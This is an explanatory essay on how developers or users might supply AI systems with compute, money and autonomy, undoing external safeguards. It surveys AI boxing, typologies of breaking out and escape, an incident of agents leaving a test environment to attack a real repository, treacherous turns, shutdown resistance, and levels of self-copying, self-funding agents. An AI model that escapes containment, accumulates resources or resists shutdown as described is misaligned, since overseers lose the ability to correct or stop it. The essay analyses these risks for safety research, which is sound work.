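# Giving an AI the resources it needs: how a developer or user could undo the safeguards, and what might prevent it

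## What is the worry?

The worry is that somebody will give an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) the machines, money or freedom it would need to do harm. A developer might do so to keep up with a competitor, or a user through carelessness. Any safeguard that depended on the AI going without these things would then fail. People often cite such safeguards in reply to fears about advanced AI. They argue that an AI is only software, which runs on machines people own and electricity people pay for, and affects the outside world only through connections people set up. They conclude that its owners can contain it, refuse it whatever it would need to do harm, or switch it off. Researchers call the outcome they fear most loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

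Developers train an AI model through a long, expensive computation that adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, or processing power, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model.

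A model alone only turns an input into an output. It becomes an AI agent when someone connects it to tools, such as a browser, a command line or a payment account, and gives it a goal to pursue over many steps. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes this as a loop in which software prompts the model for a plan, carries out an action and reports back. An agent's permissions are what it is authorised to do, such as spend money or delete files. Its autonomy is its freedom to act without a person approving each step.

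External limits are safeguards that depend on what an AI can reach or is allowed to do. Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* describes the usual ones in consumer and business products. A person must confirm high-stakes actions such as moving money or running code, developers confine the agent's tools to a closed environment, or sandbox, and a kill switch cuts the network connection or suspends the session when the agent behaves oddly. Someone with the right access can change any of these settings. Alignment, by contrast, concerns what the AI is disposed to do. Alignment is what keeps an agent that has the password to a bank account from taking the money, while withholding the password is an external limit.

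Software is not always easy to stop. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), the computer scientist Tom Dietterich recalled that programs often damage a file system before the user manages to kill them, and added that some old computer viruses probably still survive on the internet. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) reports that the Slammer worm, which had no real intelligence, infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Still, people have lived with malicious software for decades, which is somewhat reassuring. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) puts the yearly damage from cybercrime and malware in the trillions of dollars but still calls it largely manageable.

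### The argument in five steps

Laid out in order, the worry is an argument with five steps:

1. Some safeguards work only because the AI lacks compute, energy, money or autonomy.
2. Other people can supply these things.
3. Someone will.
4. The supply is hard to reverse.
5. The AI, or whoever directs it, then does serious harm.

Step 1 is a causal claim, so a tester has to compare the same system with and without a resource and show that the resource makes the difference. The step does not cover every safeguard. For example, a model trained to refuse to help build a weapon may well still refuse when it has a large budget. The four resources are also not independent. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that companies such as Amazon and Google rent out computing power by the hour, so an AI with money could buy a great deal of compute, electricity included, for a short time. Withholding chips therefore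 does little to limit the compute available to an agent with a funded account.

An AI with enough permissions can also be dangerous without exceptional ability. Kaj Sotala, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, observes that a person of ordinary intelligence could start a world war if they had authority over a nuclear power's arsenal. The same is true of a machine in that position. How capable an AI must be before it is dangerous depends in part on what people already let it control, so testing the model alone will not reveal that threshold.

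Whether other people can supply the resources depends mostly on what the model needs to run, what that costs, and who sells it. The best evidence for predicting whether someone will supply them is what people have granted AI systems so far and what motives they would have for granting more. The prediction is about the least careful people who could do so, so finding that most developers are cautious would not refute it.

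The claim that these resources are hard to take back is more difficult to test. Useful evidence would come from attempts to shut down a server whose operator objects, recall weights after publication, or disconnect a system on which a business has come to rely. Computer viruses and worms are a partial analogy, since they copy themselves, as an AI with access to its own weights might. They need far less hardware than a large model, which makes them harder to remove, but they cannot adapt to the people hunting them, which makes them easier to remove.

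Besides resources, step 5 requires either an AI with harmful aims or a person who directs it to harmful ends. An AI with money, servers and full autonomy does no great damage if its aims and its user are harmless. Sotala and Yampolskiy hold that the aims need not be hostile, because indifference to human values would be enough in a sufficiently powerful system. Drawing on work by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, they argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and that an agent can pursue its goal only while it keeps running. Even an agent with ordinary goals therefore has reasons to acquire resources and to resist shutdown.

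Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, also expects the aims of advanced systems to become harder to predict, according to IBTimes UK's *'We Can't Outthink Them'* (2026). A commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) objected to describing AI systems as going rogue. He argued that in an incident involving Anthropic's agents, the agents had done exactly what people told them to do. On this reading, the danger comes less from the AI's aims and more from its instructions, but the argument still holds because bad or careless instructions can also do harm.

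It also matters what counts as "serious". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio uses the term "potentially rogue AI" only for an autonomous system whose behaviour could be catastrophic for a large share of humanity. Sotala sets the threshold for a catastrophe at ten million deaths. Fraud, or an attack on a hospital's computers, falls far below both thresholds and needs far fewer resources. Evidence that an agent can commit fraud therefore supports a weaker version of step 5 than the one that worries these writers.

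The conclusion depends on all five steps, so doubts about them compound. If someone gives each step a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier steps hold, the probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. This also means that preventing any one step is enough to prevent the outcome.

### Given, taken or gradual

Multiplying probabilities along one chain of events can also mislead, because other chains may lead to the same outcome. Sotala's analysis centres on this point. He writes that most discussion of the risk has followed a single story, in which a research group builds a very capable AI and wants to keep it under strict control, but the AI breaks free. Critics rightly find such a specific story improbable. Sotala answers that an AI could come to act freely, with enough resources to matter, in several other ways, and that at least one of them is more likely to happen than any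 particular one.

The most direct way to undo the safeguards is for a person or an organisation to deliberately give the AI compute, energy, money, access or autonomy. Nobody has to defeat a safeguard, because the person entitled to remove it does so. Sotala includes cases in which the makers release the AI outright or put it in charge of a large company and its resources. The motives he lists range from competitive pressure to desperation.

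An AI might instead take what it needs. Sourbut's typology, published in October 2026, divides this into four types. Breaking in means gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, through technical means or trickery. Breaking out means getting past the containment around the AI itself. Sourbut says both have already happened, and his running example is the 2026 incident in which, as Northeastern University recounts, OpenAI models left a simulated hacking exercise and attacked the real data repository Hugging Face. He regards the other two types, full escape and insider infiltration, as hypothetical, though perhaps near. The difference between breaking out and full escape matters for step 4, because a developer can still switch off an agent that has left its test environment if the model runs on the developer's machines, but could not switch off one that had escaped fully.

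People can also come to depend on AI gradually, without ever making a decision they would recognise as handing over control. In one of Sotala's scenarios, companies, governments and individuals turn over one function after another to AI systems that perform well and earn a profit, until too much depends on those systems for anyone to remove them. In another, an AI officially only advises a corporation, but its advice has always been right and no employee will risk their job by going against it. Sotala and Yampolskiy see an early hint of this pattern in medicine. As doctors came to trust APACHE, an expert system that gave clinical advice, following its recommendations could become routine and challenging them difficult, so that the program in effect made the decisions. They apply the same reasoning to robots that point out hostile snipers to soldiers. If the soldiers always fire where the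 robot points, their role is already a formality, and giving the robot its own gun would change little else.

Actual events are harder to sort. Newport blames the companies for the incidents of 2026, and calls it "spectacularly negligent" to equip agents with powerful hacking tools and let them run unwatched for days. In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) denies that AI can think for itself or act independently. He notes that OpenAI's agents got into outside databases, including Australian and US government ones, apparently with no restriction in place to stop them. Both writers use these points to argue against talk of rogue machines. Their accounts still fit the argument well, because when an agent with internet access and hacking tools breaks into a system, it does so partly because of what people gave it. The worry also remains if Higgins is right that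 AI has no agency. If an AI is purely a tool, whoever supplied and directed it is responsible for what it does with new resources, and step 5 already allows for that.

The routes need different defences. Stronger containment helps against an AI that would otherwise break out, but it doesn't stop an owner from letting it out. Gradual dependence is even harder to legislate against, because each step may be a sensible purchase.

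### From confinement to release

The early academic debate was mainly about AIs breaking out, and whether people could safely use a very intelligent machine by keeping it in a closed environment, an approach known as AI boxing or confinement. Roman Yampolskiy, borrowing from computer security, defined the task as restricting an AI to an environment from which it cannot communicate without authorisation.

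In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers described a "leakproof singularity", in which developers would raise advanced AI inside a simulated world with no influence on the real one, watch it, and release it only if it proved safe. But he noted that an AI is of no use or interest to people unless it affects them in some way, and that merely observing the simulation lets information out. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed the practical options in 2012. Guards could wipe the AI's memory after each run, mix in questions to which they already knew the answers, leave tempting resources in forbidden places as a trap, or give several AIs the same problem and compare the results. The three also considered nesting simulated worlds inside one another, but saw little promise in it.

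In all these proposals, making the AI safer also makes it less useful. Yampolskiy's compromise was to ask the machine only "safe questions", which a human could in principle answer unaided, such as which of two candidate cancer treatments to investigate first. This would rule out most of what a superhuman intelligence would be useful for.

The earlier debate was about whether confinement would work, but Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey used the trade-off to question whether everyone who built artificial general intelligence (AGI) would want to confine it. AGI means AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of domains. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that an AGI's creators have a reason to let it out, because it could serve them better if it acted freely. Confinement would solve the problem only if every successful project adopted it, at least until someone had built AGI that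 was safe without it, and "we cannot trust everyone to be responsible enough to contain their AGI systems".

They applied the same reasoning to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Its owners could turn it into an autonomous agent fairly easily, and many would have an incentive to. This argument was based on incentives, not experiments, and was published before today's language models existed. The claim that conversion is easy has held up, since developers now commonly build agents by connecting a question-answering model to tools. Sotala and Yampolskiy still thought cheap, ready-made confinement software was worth developing as a first line of defence, because a team that reached AGI unexpectedly might have invested little in security. But they warned that the software could lead such teams to think they had done enough.

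### Is alignment the real safeguard?

Some would answer that this attention to resources is misplaced because people's safety depends mainly on alignment. On this view, a well-aligned AI does no harm with money and servers, and a badly aligned one that is far more intelligent than its guards will find a way around the limits whether or not anyone helps it. Withholding resources then matters only for systems that are badly aligned but not yet very capable. Much of the support for this view comes from Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves, who report an apparent consensus that external constraints might gain time with less advanced systems but would be useless against a truly superintelligent one. They conclude that in the long run people will need to guarantee the safety of AIs that act freely.

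This is hard to fault as a claim about the long run, but it is a weaker reason to neglect external limits now. Sourbut describes the science of misalignment as underdeveloped, and while that remains so, people have to deal with the in-between systems. Limits are also easier to check than an AI's values. An auditor can find out whether an agent has access to a bank account, but Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that an AI that behaves well in every test may be driven by something quite different from the values it appears to have, and may act on it in a new situation.

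Alignment, like confinement, depends on universal adoption. According to the survey, nearly all AGIs must be safe, or something must prevent the rest from doing considerable harm. A developer careless enough to give an agent an open budget may be equally careless about its training.

It also matters whose intentions the AI follows. An AI that faithfully serves its user is more dangerous in the hands of a user who means harm. Gradual dependence could go wrong even if every user meant well. Jan Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment*, as summarised in a blog post by the research group EleutherAI, argues that incentives could erode human control across a whole society, and that aligning AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it. Reliable alignment in every system would rule out one half of step 5, the AI with harmful aims. The harmful user would remain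 a danger unless the AI were also disposed to refuse that user.

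## Why would anyone hand an AI what it needs, and is one person enough?

The third step of the argument is that somebody will supply the compute, energy, money or autonomy that a dangerous AI lacks. Doing so looks like an obvious mistake, so why would anyone do it? Sotala lists five motives: profit or competitive pressure, ethical or philosophical conviction, confidence that the AI is safe, desperation, and crime or terrorism. Companies and criminals already act on some of these. For the others, the evidence is mostly what people say they would welcome, which is weaker evidence of what they will do.

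### Profit and competition

Sotala notes in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that businesses have long automated whatever they could, both to cut costs and because machines often do the work better. A capable enough AI in charge of a company could think faster than its managers, handle more information and work for a single purpose without office politics. To get those benefits, an owner has to give the AI authority over the company's money and systems. Once some firms do this, their competitors risk falling behind unless they follow, ideally with AIs that are smarter and freer to act. Sotala expects this pressure to start while AI systems are still good at only a few tasks, and to grow as they become more general.

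Sotala grants that fear of an expensive malfunction may restrain large, established companies, but a startup may see autonomous AI as its chance to overtake them. His example of firms tolerating such risk is algorithmic trading, in which software buys and sells without a person approving each order. In 2012 a software glitch cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million. Trading firms know that such losses are possible and still trust programs with enormous sums. The case is evidence of how owners weigh risk against profit, but not much evidence of what an AI would do with the money, because Knight's software had no aims of its own.

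AI developers now rely heavily on their own systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026 and speeds up the development of its next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote, in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Being Against Handoverism*, that opposing a handover is easy in principle, but that for decades nothing has predicted an organisation's success better than betting on the machines. Whatever their original goal, roon wrote, organisations end up "giving more of oneself to it". Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* similarly forecasts that as AI systems improve, refusing to defer to them on more and more decisions will become uncompetitive.

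States compete too. Sotala describes the US military's aim of moving the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop", where a person must order each potentially lethal action, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and can step in. Human Rights Watch reported in 2012 that the operators of some missile-defence systems had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala calls those systems automatic, not autonomous, because they followed preprogrammed steps, but they illustrate how a need for speed can leave a person no time to use their veto. In February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that fully autonomous weapons may eventually be necessary to defend democracy if adversaries deploy them first, as Mills (2026) recounts in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. A government that reasons this way could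 build such weapons even if it dislikes them.

Competition can also lead people to give AI resources little by little, without any single large grant. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, it can weaken the means by which people steer society, such as voting and consumer choice. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubts that this is happening as fast as many expected. In an October 2026 lecture, he said that people who held this view five or ten years ago would have predicted far more joblessness from today's AI than there is (The Harvard Crimson, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus”*). He conceded that he could be wrong if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors. So far, there is strong evidence that competition leads firms to delegate tasks to AI, but little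 evidence that it will lead them to hand over whole companies.

### Conviction

Some people might free an AI because they thought it was right. Sotala cites the philosopher David Gunkel, who in 2012 raised the question of whether machines could have moral rights. If they can, confining one for the convenience of others may wrong it, as it would wrong a person. Sotala adds that a designer might reach the same conclusion without believing that the AI can suffer, because they had come to see it as something like their child and felt that it deserved to act for itself. Parents do not demand proof that a grown child will never hurt anyone, and such a designer could find it just as unreasonable to demand that proof of an AI. They would also have a reason to provide for the AI, since it could do little with its freedom if nobody paid to run it.

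Others would welcome AI as humanity's successor, a view called successionism. Successionists hold that an intelligence that outlived and surpassed humanity would carry on what people began, and that human extinction need not be a failure if something better took humanity's place. The essayist Ginevra Lily Davis proposes that creating our successors might fulfil humanity's purpose. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes her description of humans as "an intermediary step" and a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer's main system. Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, has also used the bootloader image, calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader", though he has also backed technology to augment the human brain so that people keep an advantage. Teslo, who rejects successionism, has heard people in San Francisco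 defend it but does not think it is common.

A milder conviction is that people should survive but let AI make the important decisions. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that it is very important to entrust most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. The writer wants these systems to reflect on philosophy and change their values as a result, but tests before the handover cannot directly examine values that an AI adopts afterwards. Human institutions also pass power to people whose values will change, as supporters of the proposal could point out. But elections and term limits let people take that power back, and an equivalent for AI would have to work against a system more capable than its overseers.

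Safety evidence may not sway someone who acts from conviction. A developer who frees an AI for profit has a reason to stop if the AI looks likely to destroy the company. But a successionist may accept even human extinction, and someone who believes an AI has a right to freedom may think that right outweighs some risk to others. None of the people named here has announced a plan to release a dangerous system, though, and many who hold such views have no powerful AI to release.

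### Confidence and desperation

Researchers will keep an AI confined only if they take the danger seriously. Sotala distinguishes confidence that an AI is too weak to be a threat from confidence that its values are good. When he wrote, AI research involved no confinement, and many systems were connected directly to the internet. He thought this was reasonable because nobody was close to building general intelligence. He hoped researchers would add safeguards as capabilities grew, but expected that to depend on each group's safety culture.

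Confidence in an AI's values can lead people to grant it much more. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, wrote that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish this. The main reason for doubt is what researchers call a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to succeed. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI risk, is sceptical of the treacherous turn, and lists this among his reasons for being more optimistic about AI and less inclined to support heavy regulation. If he is right, a long record of good behaviour is good evidence of good values, and it is sensible to give an AI more freedom because of it.

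Desperate people might free an AI even if they think it could be dangerous. Sotala takes this point from James Miller, who in 2012 gave the examples of someone close to death and someone on the losing side of a war. Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of surviving without the AI's help and a 5% chance with it, after allowing for the possibility that it kills them too. A patient who cares only about their own survival would free it, however many other people it might kill.

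Some people who are not dying reason similarly. A developer at one of the large AI companies told Teslo that rule by a benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and that it was "still much better" than everyone dying. His argument depends on his belief that nobody can stop superintelligence from being built. For anyone who thinks it can be stopped, not building it is a third option, so preferring AI rule to death is not enough reason to choose AI rule.

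### Crime and terrorism

Sotala names crime and terrorism among the motives without giving an example. Criminals already accept harm to others, so the dangers that would deter a responsible company do not deter them. An agent that works unsupervised also lets one person attack many targets at once. In October 2026 a hacker used AI agents to breach more than a hundred company websites, including that of the appliance maker SharkNinja, according to The Harvard Crimson.

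That hacker was using agents rather than setting them free. A thief wants the proceeds, and so has good reason to keep control of the tool that brings them in. A terrorist who wants destruction for its own sake has less need to control the agent once it is running. The SharkNinja case therefore supports the claim that criminals will equip AI agents and use them against victims, but it is weaker evidence that anyone will give up control of one permanently.

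### The dispute of November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people in Silicon Valley began to use the word "handoverism" for the idea that humanity should choose to entrust its future to AI. In his lecture, Ball had described a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force of society. He said that people share this consensus because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and that he despises the consensus. His essay version, Ball (2026), *The Silent Consensus*, appeared on OpenAI's website on 18 November.

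A week later the news site Axios turned the idea into a public dispute between companies. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems (AI far more capable than people). Mills described their reasoning as follows. Once an AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone else, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive far less or not at all.

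The report also included remarks by Amodei. In February 2026 he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" once society had had time to adapt. In 2024 he imagined AI systems leading scientific research and giving orders to humans. He also suggested a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, a judgement that could come from human values. But he also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei had publicly advocated human control of AI many times, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Mills also quoted rivals, including Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI leader, who opposed any "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,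 who said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he compared the question to old arguments for autocracy, saying that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling it "a terrible idea" to hand governance to AI. He described his view as mixed on tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. More autonomy there is "clearly desirable in many cases" and will save many lives, he wrote in a passage quoted in *Anthropic CEO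 pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026). But he would consider limiting how autonomously AI builds its own successors, and slowing or stopping some deployments to give people time to adapt to job losses.

Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him on that point. Axios stood by its reporting. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

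Outside observers disagreed about how much the denial was worth. Mowshowitz thought the Axios framing was uncharitable and found the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. He pointed out that AI already makes some decisions whenever it works on a programming task. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argued that Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders make it reasonable to infer that Amodei supports a handover. Williams also cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports one. A personal estimate is much weaker evidence than a survey, and Teslo had been living in San Francisco for three weeks when her essay appeared.

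The companies' stated positions are closer than the quarrel suggests. Castro reports that Altman, too, has called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Mowshowitz objects that the labs reject a handover without having a better plan. He considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

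Amodei distinguishes giving an AI authority from giving it tasks, but both require many of the same resources. An AI that designs a drug or writes software from start to finish needs compute, tools and long periods of working without approval, which are much of what a governing AI would need. A company can therefore sincerely oppose a handover and still give an AI many of the resources that people worry about. The company does supervise the AI and keep a way to withdraw those resources. Supporters of a handover also set conditions. Alexander requires the AI to be fully aligned, Bentham's Bulldog requires it to be well tested, and the employees in the Axios report want authority to pass safely. Much then depends on who decides that the conditions have been met.

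### One willing person among many

One person or organisation with the means is enough to make the third step true. Suppose that *n* actors could each supply a dangerous AI, that each has the same probability *p* of doing so, and that they decide independently. Each declines with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them decline with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one goes ahead is

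P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, a single actor gives P = 1%. With 10 actors, P is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, and with 100 it is about 63%. It passes 50% at 69 actors. More time raises P in the same way as more actors. If the 1% is a yearly figure and each year's decision is independent, 10 actors make 100 decisions over ten years, which again gives about 63%.

The figure of 1% is only an illustration, and in reality some actors are far more willing than others. If actors decide independently, then for a given average, P is lowest when they are all equally likely to go ahead, as the formula assumes. Unequal willingness raises it. Among 100 people, an average of 1% could mean that each has a 1% chance of going ahead, but it could also mean that 99 never would and one certainly will, in which case P is 100%.

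Independence is a much more doubtful assumption. Developers read the same research, live under similar laws and watch one another, so their choices tend to be correlated. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an all-out race, in which each of 100 actors has a 20% chance of releasing a dangerous AI, and that outside a race nobody would. Each actor's overall probability is still 1%, but P falls from 63% to about 5%. Correlation therefore weakens the argument considerably, although it also means that when releases do happen, about 20 actors release an AI instead of one or two. The motives on Sotala's list are also not all correlated with each other. A norm that restrained every major company would have little effect on a terrorist or on someone who believed that AI deserved its freedom.

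### The most optimistic judge decides

The more people who are able to give an AI what it needs, the more likely it is that one of them will do so by mistake, even if they all mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which each member can take some action alone and wants to do so only if it benefits everyone. The members' estimates of the benefit contain random errors. If the action is harmful, most of them may see that, but the one with the highest estimate may not, and one person is enough to take the action. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item is worth. The average estimate may be quite accurate, but whether someone acts depends on the highest one, which tends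 to be further off in larger groups.

In their model, the action has a true value V*, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each judge sees V* plus an error and goes ahead if the total is positive. If F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x, a single judge wrongly approves a harmful action with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), and the chance that at least one of N judges does so is 1 − F(−V*)ᴺ. This is the earlier formula with *p* explained as honest error. If V* = −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a single judge goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one judge goes ahead is about 50% with four judges and 82% with ten.

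One of the paper's historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The AI equivalent would be several developers with similar systems, where most think theirs is too risky to release but one has test results that look reassuring. That developer could be competent and sincere. The others' caution would achieve nothing unless it affected that developer's decision.

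Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position follow a principle of conformity, becoming just reluctant enough to act alone to cancel the curse. They can share their evidence and reasoning first. Where that is impractical, each can estimate how good the action would be, assuming everyone else has judged it worse. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each of two judges should act only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. A developer following the principle would want to know, before freeing an AI, why nobody else who could do so had gone ahead. The principle helps only with people who act for the common good and are willing to follow it, so it addresses confidence and some kinds of conviction, but not crime.

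*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history often favours people who acted alone, such as Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis. It quotes a concession from the 2016 paper by Bostrom and colleagues that universal conformity might not have had a net positive effect in the past, since mavericks began much of what people now recognise as progress. Bostrom and colleagues answer that other forces may have suppressed independent action so strongly that the curse brought it closer to the right level. This is a good objection to conformity as a general rule, but it is weaker where a single mistake could be global and permanent. The 2016 paper also finds the curse milder for actions that people can undo, so for AI the strength of the objection depends on whether people can withdraw what they have granted.

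The critic also holds that people already understand the harms in fields such as weapons technology, so well-meaning individuals acting alone are at most a minor factor. That is harder to defend for AI, because well-informed people disagree about whether the central danger is real. Barnett and Mowshowitz, for example, have both thought about it at length and reached very different conclusions.

### When one grant is too little

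The number of actors who matter may be small, because only a few companies hold the strongest models. If five actors each have a 1% chance of giving an AI what it needs, the chance that at least one does is just under 5%. But these companies also face the most intense competition, so 1% may be too low. At 10% each, the chance is 41%. The number of actors also soon grows. A company that sells access to an agent lets every customer decide how much money and freedom to give it, and a developer that publishes a model's weights adds everyone able to run them.

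The formula should count only actors who are both willing and able to supply enough. People have already given AI agents their own wallets, but an agent with a few hundred dollars is far from able to threaten a country. If one person in a hundred is willing and only one in twenty of those could provide enough, *p* falls to 0.05%, and P for 100 people is about 5%. How much is enough depends largely on the compute the model needs. Small grants can add up if several people contribute or if the agent earns money with what it receives. The claim that one person suffices is convincing for someone who runs a large company or a government, but for a private individual with a laptop it needs a further argument about how the AI would grow from there.

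Other AI systems might be able to contain an AI that someone had given the resources it needs. According to Mowshowitz, Boaz Barak thinks people could use AI systems to monitor and control other AI systems, and could keep aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones never become able to endanger the world. If most compute and money stayed with systems under human direction, one careless donor would create a local problem that the other systems could contain, much as security teams contain most malicious software. But Mowshowitz also reports that Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the current path, and does not know how to set the limit on the rate of progress that his alternative requires.

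*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that a balance between many powerful AIs would not last. It compares this to a one-round prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, even though all would be better off if nobody did. It says whoever attacks first probably wins, because their AI can hide while it rapidly improves its own intelligence and weapons. This assumes that an AI can improve itself very fast and in secret. If improvement takes large data centres, the defenders have time to notice and a clear advantage in resources. If it mainly takes better software, a modest grant of resources could be enough to overturn the defenders' lead.

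Defending against a freed AI in this way creates a risk of its own. Defenders who must respond within seconds cannot approve each action, as operators of missile-defence systems have already found. They would have to give their own AI systems large amounts of compute and permission to act unsupervised, and those systems might not be safe.

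## What does an AI need to run without its makers?

To run without its developer, an AI model needs a copy of its weights, chips to run them on, electricity, and an income to pay for the chips and power. It also needs accounts with suppliers, some of which check their customers' identity. One donor could supply most of this, but the model would also have to keep working for months with nobody to fix its mistakes.

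| What the AI needs | Could one donor supply it? |
|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Yes, for an open-weight model. For any other model, only the developer or someone who steals the file |
| Chips | Enough to run a model, but rarely enough to train a leading one |
| Electricity | Enough for a server |
| Income | A starting sum, or an allowance for as long as the donor keeps paying |
| Accounts that pass identity checks | Yes, in the donor's own name |
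| Reliability over months | No, because it depends on the model |

A donor who stays to repair the agent can make up for poor reliability, but the agent then still depends on a person.

### Training and running

Training a leading model takes far more compute than running it, because the model has to process an enormous amount of data. To finish in a reasonable time, developers have to split that work among thousands of chips. Peter Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run.

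The minimum number of chips depends on memory, because the model's weights normally have to fit in the chips' own memory while it runs. Peter Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte. A common type of data-centre chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need 13 of them. Newer chips hold more, and one server with eight of them can be enough. Smaller models run on a single chip.

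The gap in energy between running one copy and training a model is just as wide. An eight-chip server draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, about as much as four electric kettles. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, has an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers, enough to run about 95,000 such servers, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* by the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, 10,000 to 100,000 training chips need between 12.5 and 125 megawatts. A shortage of power, or a refusal to connect a new site to the grid, can delay a training run of that size. It does little to stop a single copy running on one server, where the electricity would cost about $250 a week at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

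Most donors could give away only an open-weight model. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A private donor can therefore hand over a model roughly as capable as those the leading companies had half a year earlier.

### The self-sovereign agent

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) names and defines an AI that needs no donor. A self-sovereign agent is a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without continuing human involvement. It has four properties. It works without real-time oversight, and it obtains and spends enough money and compute to do without a fixed human sponsor. It can move or copy itself between machines, so that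 no single actor can easily shut it down, and it can change its strategies and tools when conditions change.

The paper treats self-sovereignty as a matter of degree and divides the path to it into four levels:

- **Level 1:** The agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts, compute and money. The sponsor can stop it by ending the process or cancelling its credentials.
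- **Level 2:** The agent controls its own funds and earns enough to cover its costs. It still runs on one host, so switching off that machine stops it, however much money it has.
- **Level 3:** The agent buys new machines and copies itself onto them. Losing one machine no longer ends the lineage, meaning the original agent and all its copies.
- **Level 4:** The agent also rewrites its own strategies, tools and code, so that it can keep going when platforms or markets change.

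Qu and colleagues accept that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. Existing agents with their own wallets, such as the chatbot Truth Terminal, mostly rely on a single source of income. The paper's central claim is that the missing parts are close enough that people should prepare now.

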